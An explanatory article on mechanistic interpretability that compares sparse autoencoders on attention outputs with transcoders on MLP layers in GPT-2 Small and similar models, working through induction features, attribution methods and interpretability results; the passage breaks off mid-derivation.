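# Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and transcoders on MLP layers: which features each finds in a transformer

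## The two methods: what each reads and what each predicts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out, piece by piece, what computation a trained neural network performs. Both re-express a language model's internal activity, a long list of unlabelled numbers, as a short list of active "features". A person can often describe a feature in a phrase, such as "this token is a surname" or "this text is inside a question". Researchers want such features because the network's own units, its neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving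 each feature its own combination of neurons. Both tools are designed to recover those combinations, and the set of features that one of them learns is called its dictionary.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alternates attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Sparse autoencoders on attention layers tend to yield features for repeated sequences, context and information moved from earlier in the text, while transcoders on MLP layers tend to yield features for particular tokens and combinations of conditions. Because this comparison changes both the layer and the tool, it doesn't by itself show that attention layers retrieve information and MLP layers combine it. Separating the two effects requires knowing exactly what each tool takes as input and what its training rewards.

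### One transformer layer

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it this way. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, the stream holds 768 numbers per position and passes through 12 layers, each with one attention part and one MLP part. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

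Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions. With the layer index left out, at position $t$:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{t} = x_{\text{pre}}^{t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{t};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{1:t}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{next}}^{t} = x_{\text{mid}}^{t} + \text{MLP}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{t}\right)$$

The order matters a good deal for what follows. The MLP receives the stream after the attention heads $h$ of the same layer have added to it. (The Pythia family of models computes the two in parallel, so there an MLP receives the attention output of earlier layers only.)

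Only attention carries information between positions in the model. A head multiplies the stream $x_s$ at each source position $s$ by a value matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_s = W_V x_s$. At position $t$, it takes a weighted sum of these vectors, $z_t = \sum_s A_{t,s} v_s$, where the weights $A_{t,s}$ are positive, add up to one and cover only the current and earlier positions. An output matrix $W_O$ then maps $z_t$ back to the size of the stream.

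Elhage and colleagues split an attention head's computation into two circuits. In the QK circuit, the head computes a query from the destination and a key from each source, takes their dot products, and passes these through a softmax, which turns them into attention weights. The OV circuit, the product $W_O W_V$, determines what a source contributes once the head attends to it. The softmax is nonlinear, but everything after it is linear. Nearly all later work therefore relies on running the model once, recording the attention weights, and treating them as constants. The head's output is then a weighted sum of the vectors the OV circuit produces from the sources.

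Unlike attention, an MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and projects the result back into the stream. It can use information from other positions only if attention has already copied that information into the current one.

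### A sparse autoencoder on attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the vectors $z$ of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix, and laid them end to end in one long vector, $z_{\text{cat}}$. In GPT-2 Small that makes 12 heads times 64 numbers, 768 in all. On these vectors they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that has to reproduce its own input:

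$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot z_{\text{cat}} + b_i\right), \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

$$\text{loss} = \left\| z_{\text{cat}} - \hat{z}_{\text{cat}} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder direction $w_i$, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction $d_i$ of length one, which it contributes to the reconstruction. For most layers of GPT-2 Small, the dictionary holds 24,576 features, 32 times as many as there are numbers in the input, so many different combinations of features can add up to the same vector. The second term of the loss penalizes activity, which favours reconstructions that need only a few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method comes from Bricken and colleagues, who applied it to MLP neurons. Kissane and colleagues followed it closely for GPT-2 Small and used a later version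 of the loss for the larger Gemma-2B.

Why stop before the output matrix? Since $W_O$ is linear, any decomposition of $z_{\text{cat}}$ turns into a decomposition of the layer's final output, and Kissane and colleagues expected the same features on either side. (Training need not agree exactly, because $W_O$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, and a squared error measured before it takes no account of that.) What they gained is bookkeeping. In $z_{\text{cat}}$ each head has its own stretch of the vector, so the sum that decides whether a feature fires separates by head, and with frozen attention weights it separates again by source position:

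$$w_i \cdot z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h w_{i,h} \cdot z_h = \sum_h \sum_s A^h_{t,s}\left(w_{i,h} \cdot v^h_s\right)$$

They call this split direct feature attribution (DFA). It shows which head and which earlier token made the feature fire. They also used one SAE for the whole layer rather than one per head, so that a feature built by several heads together could appear as one feature.

### A transcoder on an MLP layer

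The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues has the same parts. It is a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and a penalty on activity:

$$g_i = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot x_{\text{mid}} + c_i\right), \qquad \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}}) = \sum_i g_i\, u_i + c$$

$$\text{loss} = \left\| \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) - \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}}) \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i g_i$$

Here $e_i$ is a feature's encoder direction and $u_i$ is its decoder direction. The transcoder differs from the SAE only in its target. It is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas the SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input.

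| | Attention-output SAE | MLP transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $z_{\text{cat}}$, the results of all heads at one position | $x_{\text{mid}}$, the stream that enters the MLP |
| Target | $z_{\text{cat}}$ again | the MLP's output |
| Encoder directions lie in | the space of head results | the residual stream |
| Decoder directions lie in | the space of head results | the residual stream |
| Part of the model it stands in for | none | the whole MLP layer, nonlinearity included |

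*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a later variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Its encoder still reads the residual stream at a single layer, but one feature can write to the outputs of several MLP layers.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Papers report two numbers for nearly every dictionary, L0 and loss recovered. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It compares the model's cross-entropy loss (its prediction error) in three cases: with the original activations, with the reconstruction, and with the activations set to zero.

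$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 4.0, and the reconstruction gives 3.2, then the dictionary has recovered 80% of the increase. Kissane and colleagues aimed for about 80%, with about 20 active features (L0). In GPT-2 Small, their results range from 99% recovered with 3 active features in layer 0 to 76% with 20 in layer 8. In the one layer of Gemma-2B that they tried, the dictionary recovered 75% with 90 active features.

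The percentage depends heavily on how much the layer mattered in the first place. Suppose the reconstruction costs 0.1 of loss in each of two layers, and that zeroing the first layer costs 0.2 and zeroing the second costs 2.0. The first dictionary then scores 50% and the second 95%, for identical damage. Kissane and colleagues warn against comparing sites by this number, and recommend that people also record the raw losses. Dunefsky and colleagues report raw losses for their transcoders, with a different floor: they replace the MLP's output by its average over the dataset, which is gentler than zero. So the published fidelity figures for attention SAEs and for transcoders are not on one scale, and nobody should read a difference between them as a difference between attention and MLPs. (On the narrower matter of SAEs against transcoders for the same MLP, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders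 at least as good.)

### Reconstructing a vector and predicting one

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input vector. If it succeeds, a sum of a few dictionary directions comes close to that vector, which is informative about what the attention layer delivered to the position but not about how the heads produced it. Bricken and colleagues also noted that, because training uses only the activations, a dictionary could in theory pick up structure in the text that the network does not use. They therefore treated a feature's effect on the model's predictions as a separate check, since the training had not optimised for it.

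A transcoder has to get from the MLP's input to its output, so each of its features joins a condition on the input to a contribution to the output. Taken together, the features are a hypothesis about the function that the MLP computes. Dunefsky and colleagues explain why they wanted this with an example. Imagine one SAE feature before an MLP that fires on Polish surnames, and another after the MLP that seems to depend on it. An experiment on one prompt can show that the first feature mattered there. It cannot show whether English surnames would have done as well, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without the later one, because the MLP's nonlinearity makes the link between the two different on every input. With transcoders in two layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position is

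$$g_i \times \left(u_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

and only the first factor depends on the text. The second is fixed as soon as training ends, and a researcher can look it up without running a prompt at all.

This is still a hypothesis, because two different mechanisms can give the same output. Ameisen and colleagues caution that a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs may use mechanisms that the original does not. To check, they perturb a feature and see whether the original model responds as the transcoder version predicts. In their experiments, the responses mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

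Features from an attention SAE are easier to trace to their inputs than features from an SAE on an MLP. A head with fixed attention weights is linear, so DFA can trace a feature exactly to the source tokens that contributed to it. DFA does not explain why the head attended to those tokens, which depends on the QK circuit. Transcoders do not explain this either. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed, as do Ameisen and colleagues, and the latter say that their method shows which information moved between positions but not why.

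### A toy layer with numbers

Take a text in which the word "river" occurs and later the word "bank". A head with only two numbers in its value vectors is at work at the position of "bank". It gives weight 0.8 to "river", whose value vector is $(1, 0)$, and weight 0.2 to an unrelated word, whose value vector is $(0, 1)$. The result is

$$z = 0.8 \times (1, 0) + 0.2 \times (0, 1) = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$

Suppose an SAE on this head has two features. The first has the encoder direction $(1, 0)$ and no bias, so it fires at 0.8. The second has the direction $(0, 1)$ and a bias of −0.3, so it is inactive because 0.2 − 0.3 is negative. The L0 for this token is therefore 1, and the reconstruction is $(0.8, 0)$, with an error of 0.2 in the second coordinate. DFA assigns all of the 0.8 to the position of "river", so a sensible label for the first feature would be "'river' came earlier".

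Suppose instead that the head had put all its weight on a single word with value vector $(0.8, 0.2)$. The vector $z$ and the active feature would not change, so we could distinguish the two cases only by tracing back to the sources.

The output matrix adds the moved 0.8 to the residual stream at "bank", along a direction that means "river earlier". The stream at that position already holds a 1 along another direction, which means "this token is 'bank'". The MLP then reads the stream through one ReLU unit, which has a weight of 1 on each of these directions and a bias of −1.5.

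| Token is "bank" | "River" moved in | Sum minus 1.5 | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The unit fires only when both conditions hold. No linear function can do this, because one that gives zero for "bank" alone and zero for "river" alone must also give zero for the two together. The unit can do it because it has a threshold. Its output also depends on attention, even though the unit has no access to other positions. If the head had given "river" a weight of only 0.2, the sum would have been 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 and the unit would have stayed off.

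Elhage and colleagues found the matching limitation in real attention heads from one-layer models without MLPs. A head that attends back to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit relates "keep" to the current word, the OV circuit relates "keep" to the predicted word, and nothing in the head relates all three. An MLP unit with one weight for "keep came earlier" and one for "this token is 'in'" could make "mind" more likely without doing the same for "bay".

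### What "type of feature" can mean

If a transcoder trained on this toy MLP learns a feature for the unit, the feature looks contextual from the texts on which it fires, because it fires on "bank" in passages about rivers and nowhere else. But the MLP's operation is local. It adds two numbers at one position and compares the sum with a threshold, after attention has already moved the information about context to that position. A feature's "type" can refer to the text on which it fires or to the operation the component performs, and here the two classifications differ.

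In attention layers too, a feature's firing pattern can look like the result of one operation when the layer performs another. In layers 0 to 3 of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found mainly features for single tokens and for pairs of adjacent tokens, which resemble table lookups. A head may attend to its own position or to the one just before and pass on that token's identity, but it still does so by computing a weighted sum.

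"Type" can also have a third meaning, the effect a feature has on the model's later computation. Kissane and colleagues describe a feature that fires inside questions and whose strongest direct effect is to raise the logit of the question mark. Another feature could fire on exactly the same tokens but have no direct effect on the logits, because only later layers use it. The direct effect is easy to approximate by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding, with an attention feature's direction first multiplied by $W_O$. Measuring effects through later layers takes experiments. Bricken and colleagues say that in a good dictionary, a feature's firing pattern and its effect should both make sense and should fit each other.

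### The contrast to expect

The toy layer gives a fairly definite prediction about operations. Attention outputs a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions, so an attention-output dictionary should have many features that represent something from earlier in the text, such as a previous word, the topic, or the token that followed last time. The last of these is induction, the prediction that a token which followed an earlier occurrence of the current token will follow it again. A computation confined to one position can't do this unless it receives information from earlier positions. Kissane and colleagues do report induction, local context and broader topic features in every model they studied, and all three families involve moving information from earlier in the text.

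An MLP reads one position at a time and applies a threshold, so its transcoder should have many features that recognise the current token and many that require several conditions at once. The toy unit can be either kind. With a weight of 1 on "this token is 'bank'", 0 on "river" and a bias of −0.5, it fires whenever the current token is "bank".

The prediction about firing patterns is much weaker, partly because of the tools. An SAE's encoder is itself a layer of ReLU units, so it can compute a conjunction that the attention layer's sum does not. For example, a feature with weights of 1 and 1 on the results of two heads and a bias of −1.5 would fire only when both heads had contributed something. Attention does check conditions when it matches queries to keys, but this happens before $z_{\text{cat}}$ is computed, and the SAE receives only the outcome. A transcoder feature, meanwhile, may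 respond only to "river earlier". It would then look as contextual as an attention feature, even though the MLP had only passed on information from a head.

A contextual transcoder feature is not by itself evidence against the division of labour between attention and MLP layers, and neither is an attention feature that seems to need two conditions. It is more useful to trace what activated the feature. For an attention feature, this means finding which heads and source tokens supplied the activation. For a transcoder feature, it means finding which earlier outputs in the residual stream pushed the encoder over its threshold. A better test would change one thing at a time, using both tools on one layer or one tool on both kinds of layer.

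## An attention-output case: the feature that predicts "board" by induction

Only attention can bring in information from another position, so induction is a good place to look for features that an attention layer produces. Kissane and colleagues describe a clear example in GELU-2L, a small research model with two layers. Their dictionary for its second attention layer has 16,384 features. In text such as "blackboard: shared black", one of these features is inactive on the first "black" and active on the second, where it makes "board" a more likely next token. The feature responds in the same way to any repeated token that came directly before "board" earlier in the text.

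In the standard account of induction, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, the model needs two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of "board", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream that this token was "black".
2. At the second "black", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches this information, and so attends to "board".
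3. The OV circuit of that later head copies the identity of "board" to the current position.

Researchers call the later head an induction head. The SAE receives only the result of the copying, so its feature represents "'board' is next by induction" regardless of which token produced the match.

### Checking the label

Labels like this are easy to get wrong, because a person who sees a pattern in the strongest examples may never find out what the feature does in ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues therefore checked whether the feature fires only in the situation the label describes (specificity) and whether it fires every time that situation occurs (sensitivity).

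To test whether the feature responds specifically to "board" induction, they wrote a proxy, a simple rule that marks each token after which "board" would come next by induction, and compared the marks with the feature's activations. Strong activations matched the proxy closely, but weak ones often did not. Among the medium-strength mismatches, they found cases of "fuzzy" induction that the rule was too simple to catch. They suggest two further causes, both plausible but untested. The first is that the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if the model tracks induction separately for each one, a dictionary of 16,384 features can't cover them all, and the SAE has to approximate the missing features with combinations of others. The second is superposition, which predicts some interference between features whose directions are not at right angles. Although there are many weak activations, they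 matter less because a feature's effect on the prediction grows with its activation. When activations were weighted by size, most of the feature's activity came from "board" induction.

The fuzzy cases may not be errors. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, presented HeadVis, a tool for finding and inspecting attention heads. The article describes fuzzy induction as the head performing induction over features. On that reading, the current token and the earlier one need to share features but don't have to be the same token. A proxy that compares tokens literally would then count correct behaviour as a false alarm.

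The sensitivity test covered a million tokens and turned up 68 positions that the proxy marked and where the feature did not fire. Kissane and colleagues read all 68. Each fitted the pattern on paper, but "board" was clearly the wrong thing to predict, often because induction pointed more strongly to another token. One of their examples is a block of program code in which "on" comes before "Board" once and then before "Challenge", "Offer" and "Adjourn". So most of the misses were faults in the proxy, at least in the judgement of the people who had proposed the label. (A count of 68 is also hard to turn into a miss rate without the total number of positions that the proxy marked.)

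Two tests count against broader labels that would have fitted many of the same examples. The first label is that the feature responds to induction in general, whatever the next token. The researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, where induction predicts nearly every token of the second copy, and the feature fired only where the next token was "board". The second label is that the feature fires whenever the model expects "board", for any reason. They wrote a sentence about a student who runs her fingernails down "a chalk", after which the model confidently predicts "board", and the feature stayed off. It came on when they put a "chalkboard" into the first half of the sentence. I find this pair of sentences more convincing than the specificity plot, because the prediction stays the same and only the source of the information changes.

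### Where the activation comes from

Kissane and colleagues used direct feature attribution over 10 million tokens to trace the "board" feature's activation, first to heads and then to source positions. Head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, both counted from zero) accounted for 94% of the variance, and independent work had already identified it as an induction head. Among source positions, earlier "board" tokens explained most of the variance overall and more than 99.9% of it for activations above 5. This matches the third step of the induction account, in which the head copies "board" itself and not the preceding "black".

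DFA needs text to run on. For a quick survey of thousands of features they used a second measure, weight-based head attribution, which needs only the trained dictionary. It cuts the decoder direction $d_i$ into one stretch $d_{i,k}$ per head and compares their lengths:

$$a_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

The scores add up to 1 over the heads of a layer. A dominant head's score is lower than its share of the decoder's squared length, because the formula adds lengths, not squared lengths. For example, in a layer with eight heads, one head might hold 90% of a feature's squared decoder length while the other seven share the rest equally. That head's stretch of the decoder has length $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$ and the others have about 0.12 each, so its score is 0.95 / 1.79, or 0.53. Head attribution can also disagree with DFA, because it uses the decoder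 while DFA uses the encoder.

The feature directly raises the logit for "board" more than for any other token. Kissane and colleagues also removed the feature from the reconstruction and measured the increase in the model's loss over 10 million tokens. Positions where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase.

DFA leaves open why head 1.6 attended to "board", but it can go further back along the copied information. In the recursive version of the method, Kissane and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalization factors fixed and repeat the following steps:

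1. Find the source position that contributes most to an attention feature.
2. Use another SAE to divide the residual stream at that position into features.
3. Attribute those features to earlier attention layers, and start again from an attention feature found there.

On the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the method traces a layer-3 feature at "She" back to two features at the token "anda", one for names that end in "anda" and the other for "Amanda". The trace stops at every MLP, and continuing it would require a transcoder.

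### Hundreds of features like it

If "board" has an induction feature, other tokens should have them too. Kissane and colleagues searched the same dictionary and found 586 features whose attribution to head 1.6 was at least 0.6. To test each candidate, they collected 200 texts containing the token that the feature promotes most. The feature had to stay off before the first occurrence of a given pair of tokens and come on before later occurrences of the same pair. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 control features with little attribution to that head.

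They estimate that the family makes up about 5% of the features that fire at all. The estimate is rough because the search would miss induction features that depend on other heads, and it also includes some features that are not about induction. A family with one member per vocabulary token would need about 50,000 features, so a complete dictionary would have to be very large if there are several such families.

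In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an earlier interim report from the same project, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a similar search in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a layer with one induction head. With a slightly looser threshold of 0.5, they found 158 candidates. Of these, 117 passed the behavioural test, while none of the randomly chosen control features did. This family of features therefore also appears in a twelve-layer model that other people trained on different data.

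### Context features and rarer families

Local context features stay active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question or a bracketed phrase, while high-level context features mark a topic and often stay active for most of a text. Kissane and colleagues examined one of each in GELU-2L.

The local example fires inside questions that begin with "Which" and promotes the question mark. Earlier "Which" tokens explain more than half of the variance in its activation, and over 95% for activations above 2. Unlike the "board" feature, it depends on several heads, and three of them each account for more than 10% of the variance. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, listed as an open problem whether many attention features are spread across several heads.

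The high-level feature fires in texts about pets and promotes words such as "dog" and "canine". Most of its activation comes from one head, which attends to earlier pet words and moves information from them to the current token. For activations above 2, these words explain more than 90% of the variance. In this case, a weighted sum over a few telling words is enough to identify the topic.

In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found more families, several of which match heads that other researchers had described before:

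| Family | What the feature does | Leading heads |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tokens | Fires on a repeated token and draws on its earlier occurrence | 3.0 |
| Succession | Fires in a sequence such as 15, 16 and promotes 17 | 9.1 |
| Names | Promotes a name that occurred earlier | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| Copy suppression | Makes a token from earlier in the text less likely | 10.7 |

At the second "black", a duplicate-token feature draws on the first "black", whereas an induction feature draws on the "board" after it. Some duplicate-token features also depend on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". The suppression family has the best independent support. *Copy Suppression*, a study of head 10.7 alone, found that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that prediction. This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's impact.

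All of these families use information from earlier positions, and all except the duplicate tokens have an obvious effect on the next prediction. Kissane and colleagues present them as illustrations, not a random sample of what attention layers do. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* warns that known mechanisms are probably overrepresented because the researchers knew what to look for.

### Sparsity, fidelity and interpretability by layer

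To estimate how many features make sense to a person, two authors inspected 30 randomly chosen features per dictionary. They left out dead features, which never fired in 100,000 inputs. For each remaining feature, they looked at the 20 strongest examples, examples from weaker activation ranges, the source tokens according to DFA, the head attributions and the direct effect on the logits. They called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern throughout.

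| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
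| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

On average, 80% of the sampled features in GPT-2 Small were interpretable. With 30 features sampled per layer, the confidence intervals are wide, and most differences between neighbouring layers could be chance. Pooling layers shows a clearer difference, with about 89% interpretable in layers 0 to 3 and 70% in layers 7 to 11. Later features may be less coherent, or they may only be more abstract and harder to recognise from a page of examples.

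The Gemma-2B row comes from one layer of one model. It shows that the method produces readable features in a model with two billion parameters, but not how their quality changes with model size.

### What all 144 heads do

Weight-based attribution also works in the other direction, from heads to features. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest attribution to that head and looked for a common theme.

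The themes of the features change loosely with depth. In layers 0 to 3, the features mostly concern single tokens, pairs of tokens and short phrases. From layer 4 they become more grammatical and abstract, covering first groups of related verbs, then phrases of reasoning and justification (head 7.9) and relations of time and distance. Layer 9 has some of the most complex concepts. Layer 10 still has heads for tense and for counterfactuals such as "would have", while layer 11 returns mainly to grammatical adjustments and the completion of common pairs. However, context features already occur in layer 0, and single-token features persist into the late layers.

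For 14 heads, all ten features belonged together. The other 130, about 90%, seemed to do at least two different jobs, which researchers call being polysemantic. Eight of the 130 had only one or two features that did not fit, and without them the share falls to 85%. The true share could be higher than the estimate, because a head whose ten features share a theme may have other roles further down the list. However, a strict view of what counts as one theme raises the estimate. For example, the annotator classed head 5.10 as polysemantic because its features concern unrelated topics, though one could equally call it a general context head.

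To check that the multiple roles were not a product of the SAEs, Kissane and colleagues tested one head without them. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both sets. A feature's type therefore can't be inferred from its head's known role, because the same head may also supply quite different features.

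The survey also helped explain why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5. The SAE features of head 5.1 mostly fired when at least two tokens in a row had matched an earlier passage, whereas those of head 5.5 needed only one. Kissane and colleagues supported this distinction with two experiments that did not use the SAE. First, they measured the average attention to the token that induction would predict, using random repeated tokens. For head 5.1 it rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the matching prefix grew longer, while for head 5.5 it was already 0.7 with a short prefix. They then took real texts with a long match and replaced one of the earlier tokens, so that only a single token still matched. The average attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 was still 0.43.

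### Attention features that look like an MLP's work

The token features of the early layers don't fit the expected contrast very well. In head 0.1, the top six features are all variants of "of". Other features in layers 0 and 1 fire on Roman numerals, or on whatever follows the letter "S" or "L". A reader could hardly tell these features from a transcoder's token features by the texts alone.

A layer 9 feature that predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half" is harder to explain. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* calls this a surprising use of attention, since the obvious way to recognise the phrase is to check several conditions at once (a number, then "and", then "a"), which seems like a job for an MLP. The feature could arise in at least three ways. The QK circuit could check part of the condition, with a query from "a" that matches only numbers a short distance back. Several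 heads could each bring in one piece of the phrase, and the SAE's threshold could then combine them. Or an earlier MLP could have already recognised part of the phrase, leaving the head to move the result. Only in the first case would the attention layer itself compute the conjunction. The interim report describes its examination of these features as shallow and doesn't decide between the explanations.

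So the contrast holds better for where the information comes from than for what the features look like. The proportions are also unreliable, because the 5% estimate for induction features comes from one layer of a two-layer model, and there are no comparable counts for the feature families in GPT-2 Small.

### Are induction features unique to attention?

Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that induction features are specific to attention outputs, because they knew of none in earlier work on MLP SAEs. This absence is weak evidence. The best-known MLP dictionary at the time, from Bricken and colleagues, was trained on a one-layer model, and the standard induction mechanism needs attention heads in two successive layers. We would therefore not expect to find induction features in that dictionary, even if MLPs can represent them.

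The hypothesis can also mean two things. One is that only attention can bring the information to the current position, which the architecture already guarantees. The other is that no MLP dictionary contains a feature that fires on induction, which is an empirical claim and could well be false. Once an induction head has written its prediction of "board" into the residual stream, every later MLP can read it, and an MLP feature could respond to it. Larger models have plenty of later layers where this could happen. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) measured how much each head of Pythia-160M contributes to induction by path patching, a method that swaps the signal along one route through the network and records the change in output. The five strongest heads were in layers 4, 5 and 9, so most of the model's later MLPs receive their output.

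A fair test would apply one kind of SAE to the attention output and the MLP output of the same layer, and run the "board" procedure on both. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but the SAEs needed for it exist. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Like Kissane's group, they took the attention activations before the output matrix. Instead of a plain ReLU, they used JumpReLU, which sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

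For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues measured how the reconstruction errors of the attention and MLP SAEs depend on a token's position in the text. The attention SAE's error rises with position and is almost flat after 100 tokens, while the MLP SAE's error peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly. Other layers, sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves. They speculate that attention is most useful for long-range dependencies, which need a good deal of earlier text, and that MLP layers do much local processing, such as detecting short phrases.

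Both curves come from the same tool, so the difference between them must have something to do with the activations, not with how an SAE differs from a transcoder. But reconstruction error is only indirect evidence of what the features represent. A head has few positions to draw on near the start of a text, so its output there may be easier to reconstruct, whatever kinds of feature the dictionary contains.

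*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs for its attention output and MLP output, and transcoders for its MLP, some with an additional linear path from input to output. A researcher could use these to look for "board" induction in three dictionaries from one layer. A match in the MLP SAE would show that the MLP's output contains the information, and the corresponding transcoder feature would show what input the MLP needed to produce it.

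## An MLP transcoder case: a feature for semicolons in citations

In the transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, feature 355 fires on the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Dunefsky and colleagues worked out what the feature responds to before reading any text that activates it. They traced its activation to the semicolon itself and to information about the citation that attention heads had moved from earlier tokens. This makes it a good counterpart to the "board" feature, since it is an MLP feature that depends on the output of attention heads.

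### A study without the text

People usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Dunefsky and colleagues worried that a researcher who already has a label in mind will look for circuits that confirm it. If the tracing method itself is faulty, the same researcher may ignore its false leads and come away with too good an opinion of it. They therefore picked nine layer-8 features at random and studied them under three rules, which make up what they call a blind case study:

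1. The researcher may not see the tokens of any prompt, and refers to prompts and tokens only by number.
2. The researcher may run the model on these prompts and use the resulting activations and circuits, as long as the tokens stay hidden.
3. The researcher may use anything that follows from the weights alone.

They settled on a hypothesis before looking at the texts and grading it. The third rule makes the exercise possible, because a transcoder's weights alone contain a good deal of information about what drives a feature.

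### From weights to contributions

The residual stream that enters an MLP is a sum of earlier outputs, so its dot product with a feature's encoder direction splits into one term for each output. Dunefsky and colleagues treat these terms as contributions to the feature's activation. They set the feature's bias aside as a constant, and they can ignore the ReLU because it changes nothing while the feature is active.

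When an earlier transcoder feature $i$ writes at the same position as the later feature $j$, its term is the product $g_i\,(u_i \cdot e_j)$. The fixed factor, $u_i \cdot e_j$, is called the input-invariant part of the connection. A researcher can use it to rank all 24,576 features in the layer-0 transcoder by how strongly each would drive feature $j$ if it fired.

If head $h$ at position $t$ gives an earlier position $s$ the attention weight $A^h_{t,s}$, then $s$ contributes to feature $j$ the amount

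$$A^h_{t,s}\,\left[\left(W_{OV}^h\right)^{\top} e_j\right]\cdot x_s$$

where $W_{OV}^h$ is the head's OV matrix, the product $W_O W_V$, and $x_s$ is the stream at the source. The bracket is the encoder direction of feature $j$ carried backwards through the head. It is a direction at the source position, and whatever lies along it there will drive feature $j$ once the head has moved it. The researchers can therefore treat the bracket like the encoder of an ordinary feature and ask which earlier features write along it:

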